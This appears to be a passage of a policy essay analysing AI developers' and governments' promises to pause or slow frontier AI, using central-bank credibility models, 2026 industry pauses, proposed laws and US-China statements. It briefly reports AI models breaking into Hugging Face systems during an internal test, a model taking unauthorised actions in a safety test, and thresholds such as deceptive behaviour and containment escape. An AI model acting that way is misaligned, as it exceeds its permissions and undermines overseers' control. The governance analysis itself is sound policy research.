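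### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made joint safety promises at the request of governments. In July 2023, seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to test their models before release, protect the models' weights and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year, but the agreement did not include a promise to pause.

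In 2025, Jennifer Wang and her co-authors used only public information to score how well the 16 companies had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was little more than half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so these scores may understate how well the weights were protected. They still show that the public had no way to check one of the most important promises.

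The companies went further in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, later 20, promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, this was the widest promise to pause that AI companies had made, and it had no exception for what rivals did, though each company would set its own thresholds.

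The companies that made the Seoul commitments had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their policies. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in March 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but did not publish one until August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them.

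The broken promises were to publish documents on time, which is far easier for a company than stopping its work. A company that misses an easy deadline gives little reason to expect it would keep a much harder promise. Meeting the deadline, however, doesn't show that a company would pause.

### The pauses of 2026

In summer 2026, two developers did pause some of their training. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models, during an internal test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

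Both companies gave up training time while competing closely with each other and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. This counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. But the incidents had embarrassed both companies, and each could describe its pause as fixing a known fault. A pledge to pause before anything has gone wrong is harder to keep, because the company is certain to lose time and has only a forecast of danger to justify the loss.

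OpenAI also introduced a more automatic kind of pause. Its new monitoring tools alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and stop the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Like Hong Kong's currency board, this doesn't require anyone to make an unpopular decision under pressure. But it stops only a single piece of work, not the company's overall progress, and OpenAI can change the settings.

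Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

Anthropic made another such decision that autumn, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted it. The company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend) than it had at the time. The passage doesn't define that standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic will have reached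 it by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed, so the company can find better methods before the run starts.

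The shorter 14-day wait could do more, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model of events that nobody has observed, and the group describes those for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single number.

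The pretraining delay might reduce the danger even if equally capable models arrive at almost the same time. Amodei said the aim was to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work on those might make the model safer. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Investors don't seem to have thought it would cost the company much, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Some may instead have reasoned that better security would make an expensive accident less likely.

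Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because they think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

Amodei attached one condition to his opposition. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement is broader than anything in the appendix about competitors, because it makes no exception for a close race. But it depends on what Anthropic's own leaders believe, and nobody outside the company could show that they had changed their minds.

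## 2023 to 2026: governments' promises to restrain AI

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, but a government can make every company in its territory slow down at once. No government has done this yet. Most of their promises since 2023 concern reports, tests and audits, and governments have already revoked or postponed some of them.

### Orders, laws and an accord

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring any company that trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share its safety test results. No known model had then used that many operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before officials had finished the detailed reporting rules. Revoking it required only his signature, and because he had campaigned on repeal, keeping the order would have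 hurt him more than dropping it.

This wasn't strictly time inconsistency, because Trump had never shared Biden's aims. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know how easily the next government can end it. The table compares four promises that still stand.

| Promise | What developers must do | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
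| EU AI Act (2024) | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | The European Parliament and member governments, if the Commission proposes it | Months of public negotiation | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding state laws | A public vote | State officials, and employees whom the law protects if they report dangers |
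| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, in force from 2027) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | The state legislature, or Congress | A public vote | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Set up internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board | Any company that signed it | Embarrassment, and perhaps the president's displeasure | Mainly the company's own auditors and board |

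The EU has already postponed part of its AI law. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 on new dates of 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. A deadline like this has the same weakness as the announcement about levees. A company that expects a delay has little reason to prepare, and the more companies are unprepared, the stronger the case for a delay. But the late standards alone might explain the postponement, so it isn't clear how much companies' expectation of a delay contributed.

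The delay did not affect the EU's rules for the most capable general models, which matter more for catastrophic risks and took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them, and to order it to withdraw a model.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal. Neither state's law now lets a regulator block a model.

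SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own promises, because a developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could withdraw a pledge to pause, but not secretly. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the law doesn't necessarily bind it to everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

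Congress could override both state laws. The White House proposed this in a framework that Congress had not enacted by July (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). A Senate draft would have combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This trade might be worthwhile, but the states would lose their laws immediately, and the protection they got in return would depend on whether federal officials used their new power.

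The accord requires even less of companies than the state laws do. Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of its board receive the reports. Companies should fix the problems they find, but no layer requires them to stop training while they do.

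Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

In December the companies agreed to hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The public will be able to see whether a company has announced a plan, but may never learn what the auditors found, because they report to the company's board.

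### What Congress might let a regulator block

Senator Adam Schiff argued in September that the law should require all AI companies to have independent monitors inside them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). By the middle of that month, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

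*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
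| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and growth in capabilities or in the resources behind them beyond a set rate |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The advantage of this power over the other two bills is that it applies before a model exists. Once a company has spent billions on training, blocking the release wastes that money and keeps the model from people who would benefit, so a regulator will be tempted to find the model safe enough. A limit on resources works more like a ban on building houses on a flood plain, because it applies before the money is spent.

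Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in AI and would give opponents time to seek a delay, though the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

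Even a strong law depends on the people who apply it. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it doubtful that Congress could protect the head of such a regulator from dismissal, so a president who wanted a model released could replace an official who blocked it. The regulator also needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under one framework, which would require the government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release, a developer could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting the centre's budget.

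### Slowing development by law

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories were asking for the ability to slow development, which governments would need before they could credibly promise to do so.

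In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, a limit on how fast AI is used to build better AI, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release, but only by following a defined procedure.

The speed limit would be a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company had built a significantly more capable model, and an agency could lengthen it. If each new model took 120 days to build with the last one's help, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 180 days. If AI later cut the work to 20 days, the same wait would quadruple the cycle to 80. The rule would therefore slow progress most, proportionally, when progress was fastest,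 without anyone having to recognise the danger at the time.

Companies could try to get round the rule by improving a model in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland's group assumes in its estimates of the delay that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Outsiders also can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so the speed limit probably wouldn't work without the evaluators.

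Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to benefit itself. There are grounds for this suspicion. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Large companies can also afford testing and paperwork that would burden small ones.

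The November plan looks less self-serving than the leaked draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and as saying that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. The waiting period would also fall hardest on the company with the most capable model, giving its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's motives matter less than the text of a law, and Congress could adopt the waiting period without anything in the plan that favoured large companies.

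Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the waiting period and think the government should be able to block models. They expect bitter disputes over each decision, though, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. They would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for a model to reach a dangerous capability. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, much as government spending is an easier target for a budget rule than the deficit.

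They disagree with Amodei mainly about China. They think the American lead is far too short for the years of slower progress they want, so a law that slows only American companies would not be enough. The early pause they favour is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

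This is a conditional promise, and deciding when to abandon it requires judging another government's intentions. The threat to resume gives China a reason to reach a deal. But China could also prolong the talks while it caught up, and American officials might disagree for months about whether it was stalling.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The US and Chinese governments each published a statement after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

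Either government could end these arrangements at any time, and the other would soon notice if nobody answered. But the channel can't reveal an incident that one side hides, and neither government promised to limit what it builds.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump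 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their published accounts. The 2026 agreement covers far more decisions but is much easier to deny. If officials disagree about whether "involved" means approving each strike or only supervising a system that chooses its own targets, they will have no text to consult. A foreign government also could not easily tell whether a person had approved a particular strike.

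Better tools might eventually make promises about AI easier to check. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing. Governments would need something like this before they could rely on a treaty to slow AI development.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 declarations need every member's consent and are not legally binding, and the United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Burnham's party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most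 powerful models, but the compact could delay British law because he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that feared such a threat might attack before the United States had the technology. The paper is about how AI is used rather than how it is developed, but a state that promised to slow development would face many of the same obstacles.

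One approach is to make a public vow, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from using its advantage and lose 5 in reputation. It would make the same vow as a peaceful government and break it later, so rivals could learn nothing from the vow. The penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter such a government. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside what a country could gain with far more powerful AI. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do so only if they still had some power over the United States. The problem resembles that of a central banker's last year in office, when concern for reputation is a weaker restraint.

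They also describe a type shift problem. Even if rivals trust the present government, voters may replace it, or its aims may change once it has overwhelming power. Foreign governments saw how quickly American policy could change when Trump revoked Biden's order.

A pause would be a stronger signal than a promise, because the United States would give up some of its lead immediately. But Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive government might accept a loss now for a much larger gain later, so the short pause that the AI Futures Project hopes would impress China might not be enough. Penalties that change what a future government wants to do are more promising, but they are hard to design, and American politicians might not accept penalties large enough to work.

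The alternative is to make the harmful act difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest consider computer hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and more speculative methods that depend on technology nobody has built. The United States would lose some of its freedom to use its own AI, but they argue that avoiding a war could be worth this. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

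They are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are uncertain about AI. Suppose a rival would attack first only if it put the chance of an existential threat from the United States above 2 per cent. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI could give any country the power to pose such a threat, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 20 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these make 3 per cent, so the United States needs to reduce the last figure only to about 13 per cent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to reduce it to 2 per cent. Reassurance is therefore easiest while powerful AI still seems remote, which is also when governments have least reason to offer it.

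## What the economic record implies for a pledge to pause AI

A company may abandon a promise to pause AI for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. People may already have acted on the promise, so that the company has had the benefit and would only lose by keeping it. Economists use the term "time inconsistency" only for this case. The promise may instead have been worth keeping only if rivals made it too, which is a collective-action problem. Or the company may have learned that it chose the wrong condition for pausing, which means the promise was badly designed.

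### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

By February 2026, Anthropic had already gained some benefits from its promise. People had joined the company or defended it because of the promise, and other developers had published similar policies. Withdrawing the promise couldn't undo any of this, just as the government in the flood-plain example couldn't undo the building of the houses.

But a company whose only problem was time inconsistency would probably have kept the promise until the day it had to pause, as the uncommitted bankers in Barro's model do, because keeping it is easy until then. It would probably also have wanted people to believe the same promise about later models, just as a central bank that creates surprise inflation this year still wants people to expect none next year. Anthropic instead withdrew its promise before it was tested and argued openly against pausing alone. If the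 main cause were that the company had already received the promise's benefits, the remedy would be a binding device, such as giving somebody else the decision.

Competition explains more. Anthropic's argument that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace was about as good in 2023 as in 2026, and the company had already added an exception for this situation in October 2024. So a pledge to pause alone may never have been worth keeping, at least for a long pause. If so, the right remedy is an agreement that covers the rivals and lets each check on the others. Binding only one careful company would have been a mistake, because it would have held that company back while the others continued.

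In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't see the situation that way, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But they would do that in a prisoner's dilemma too. The answer depends on whether they would rather have everyone slow down than everyone race. If they wouldn't, no voluntary agreement will hold them, and only a law could.

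Karnofsky himself mainly blames bad design. The people who wrote the early policies had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Karnofsky also thought that protecting models against state hackers might mean pausing for years. These were real discoveries, and they call for a better condition. But if design had been the main problem, Anthropic could have written a better condition for pausing even if its competitors did not. Instead, it made its promises of delay depend on its competitors, which suggests that competition mattered most.

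### How much can trust support?

The earlier condition for a central bank's reputation also works for a pledge, with one addition. Outsiders can see inflation, but they may not see a secret training run. If trust is worth V to a developer in each period, δ is the weight it gives to the next period, and p is the chance that others detect a breach and never trust it again, the pledge holds if

gain from breaking it ≤ p × Vδ/(1 − δ)

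The figures below are an illustration with V set to 1. Nobody has measured what trust is worth to an AI developer.

| Weight on the next period | Chance of detection | Largest gain that trust can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 |

If developers believe, rightly or wrongly, that the race is decisive, the pledge is weaker in two ways. Suppose a developer with a δ of 0.9 thinks there is a 40 per cent chance in each period that somebody will win permanently, after which trust no longer matters. The next period then counts for only 0.54 as much as the present one, and trust can outweigh a gain of at most about 1.2. The gain from breaking the pledge also rises, because even a short lead might settle the race.

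This may be too gloomy. A winner would probably still need staff, customers and a government willing to let it operate. American developers have also stayed within a few months of one another, which suggests no lead so far has been decisive.

The value of trust may be small for other reasons. After protests by its employees, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition. Wildeford uses this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to argue that companies can withdraw promises with little immediate penalty unless governments and the public hold them to account. A company may also lose less trust when people disagree about what counts as a breach. Anthropic changed its policy openly, so people were certain to find out, but while some observers thought it had broken a promise,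 others welcomed its honesty. If half the people whose trust matters forgive the company, V falls by half.

A deposit would depend less on public opinion. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. A developer could do the same. If detection were certain and the developer in the decisive race deposited something worth 5, its pledge could withstand a gain of 6.2 instead of 1.2. Someone would still have to decide whether the developer had broken the pledge, and the deposit might later prove too small.

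### Agreements between rivals

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the view that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that this is not always true in theory. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

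If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't. At levels of danger in between, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit if both race, and 0.340 if it slows down alone for a while. With the same figures, their formulas give two equally advanced companies 0.40 each if both keep pace with safety. So neither company wants to slow down first, although both would be better off if they both kept pace with safety.

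The companies can sustain restraint if each threatens to race for ever once the other breaks away. The threat doesn't need a court or a regulator, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing. If companies can hide new models until they release them, a cheat can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint therefore survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. But they assume that the companies know how dangerous the race is, and real developers disagree about that.

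*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause, one six months behind the other. With invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If it is, the other country resumes its own work and both get 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat to deter cheating. But at that rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which is a poor safeguard if its success could be catastrophic.

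The agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work ever faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what each country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The five-year joint pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much cheaper inspection or some limit on the growth of computing power.

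Inspectors would also have to monitor research, since better methods can make models more capable without more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can currently advance the most capable AI. Both facts should make secret work easier to find, although monitoring researchers will help less as AI takes over more of the research.

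An agreement need not cover everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Careless developers work faster, but they may lose everything in a disaster. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that developers become cautious on their own when the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, society does better if everyone hurries. Between those figures, developers hurry even though they would all be better off being cautious.

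A penalty for all careless work helps in that middle range but discourages useful work when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to pledge, and penalized only those who pledged and then cut corners. Cautious developers used safe methods only with partners who had also pledged. This led to good results at every level of risk, whether the penalty came from the other developer or from an institution.

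Anthropic made its 2023 promise alone, with no penalty for breaking it. California's SB 53 comes closer to an enforceable pledge because it penalizes a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. In Han and colleagues' model, the only harm from a disaster is that the careless developer loses its winnings, so hurrying can look best for society even when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If a disaster could harm everyone, it would no longer make sense to leave developers alone just because they hadn't pledged.

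### What AI developers could borrow

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks a little like an independent central bank. But a central bank sets interest rates itself, whereas Anthropic's board only had to consult the trust before changing the promise to pause. A closer copy would let trustees decide whether each large training run could begin. Even then, a cautious developer could lose its place at the frontier to a less cautious one, whereas a cautious central bank keeps control of its country's inflation even if banks abroad are less cautious. Trustees would also have few chances to show how they would behave, and might face only one decision that really mattered. The Federal Reserve votes on interest rates about eight times a year, and people learned to trust it under Volcker by watching it for years.

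Evaluators who work inside a company are more like fiscal councils, since they can check its figures but can't stop its work. Britain's council mattered in 2022 because investors sold government bonds within days when its forecast was missing. An AI company that excluded its evaluators might not suffer the same way, because many of its investors want it to move fast. Evaluators also lack an agreed measure. A fiscal council can report that the deficit is 3.4 per cent of GDP, but even with access to private figures, METR found it hard to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold Anthropic had set for itself on automated research.

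The exits in AI pledges are mostly less safe than the gold standard's wartime clause, because they often depend on what a rival has built and how well the rival has protected it, and the company that would gain from leaving usually judges this itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a general trade-off between how easy a condition is to verify and how accurately it tracks the danger. For example, anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Finke also expects companies to spend heavily on meeting a condition for ending a pause, whatever the condition's purpose, while others may try to keep the pause in place after AI has become safe.

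Finke looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that stated when the whole treaty should end. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke also recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has needed to build a frontier data centre, so the other countries could respond before a newcomer overtook them.

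Companies could add a notice period to their pledges now. SB 53 lets a developer explain a change after making it, but people who relied on a promise need a warning before the developer withdraws it. Notice also has a drawback, because companies that know when a pause will end can spend its last months preparing to race.

Numerical limits are easiest to enforce when somebody without a stake in the result produces the number, as a statistical office does for unemployment. In AI, the closest equivalent is a measure of computing power. But Finke points out that a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop progress, because better data and methods would still improve models. A threshold based on what AI can do tracks the danger more closely, but people dispute whether models have reached it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes thresholds that somebody might have written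 in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive or an escape from containment in a toy example, and argues that AI has now met or nearly met them all. The post concludes that companies should pause, though others might conclude that the thresholds were too low.

A statute can bind every company in a country, which solves the problem of domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Voluntary pledges may also gain legal force without a new statute. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers adopt a safeguard, a developer without it risks having to pay for the resulting harm. By the same reasoning, a leading company that drops a safeguard may make it easier for others to drop it too.

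But lawsuits come only after the harm, and most of the economic remedies also rely on correcting mistakes. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Pennsylvania that collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A country can recover from a year of high inflation or a broken currency peg, and voters and investors can then punish those responsible. If an AI disaster were irreversible, there might be no later chance to punish anyone.

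### Limit the danger or limit the delay?

Even a company that intended to keep its promise would not know how long it might have to pause, because nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger. In a second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for development. Gan assumes that the developer obeys.

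Gan's scenario takes several of its figures from the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control. The regulator allows a delay of 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up, for a total of 30. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all the company's computing power and were as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. If they were less than 0.57 times as productive, they would need more than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

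Gan also describes a plan that would work if safety research were at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The company would spend the first year entirely on safety, then develop its models on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power would have quadrupled by then, so capability research would need only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers would get nothing for 30 months. A company seems unlikely to accept that voluntarily, and a government seems unlikely to hold it to the plan after the first year, when customers would be asking for their service back.

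Anthropic's original promise resembled a ceiling without a deadline, because the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes a year late if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months late if it is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. Keeping such a promise therefore causes the longest delay when safety is hardest to achieve, which is also when breaking it would be most dangerous.

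A fixed delay has the opposite weakness, because everyone knows how long it will last but not how much safety it will bring. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that made researchers use models 21 months old would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models. Even then, a one-year pause near the start would lower the chance by about 5 points, because the early models are less dangerous and the company would later have more computing power to pass through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that faster progress isn't more dangerous in itself, which is far from certain. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than 21 months, so these figures don't show that it would do harm. They do suggest that extra time helps reliably only if people use it for safety research that works.

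### The case for discretion

Nobody has shown that a promise ever made a developer pause, and the pauses of 2026 apparently happened without a promise that required them. The comparison isn't a fair test of promises, because the models of 2026 were more capable than earlier ones and had caused more alarming incidents. But the pauses do show that developers with discretion sometimes choose restraint.

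Blinder and McCallum argued that a central banker who understands the economy doesn't need to be bound. A developer that takes the danger of AI seriously may not need to be either, because it would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that face a high enough risk slow down without any pledge.

Rules can also go badly wrong when people write them before they understand the problem. If the imagined thresholds of 2020 had been binding, developers might have stopped at models that proved useful and taught safety researchers something. The Fed's 2020 promise slowed its response when inflation rose, and economists understand inflation far better than anyone understands advanced AI. Laws can be just as hard to correct. Wildeford points to a US environmental review law that has delayed clean-energy projects for years.

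Strict promises may not even motivate people well. Karnofsky found that the difficult but achievable goal of building strong filters against misuse got many parts of Anthropic working together. The much harder goals for later models seemed too remote to create the same urgency. He compares this to a runner, who will finish faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

Kydland and Prescott replied that people act on what they expect a policymaker to do later. This applies more clearly to governments than to developers. If companies expect a regulator to give way, it is in the same position as the flood-plain government. A developer deciding whether to pause has a different problem, because its rivals may continue whether or not they expect it to pause. Binding the regulator could therefore help even if binding a single developer would not.

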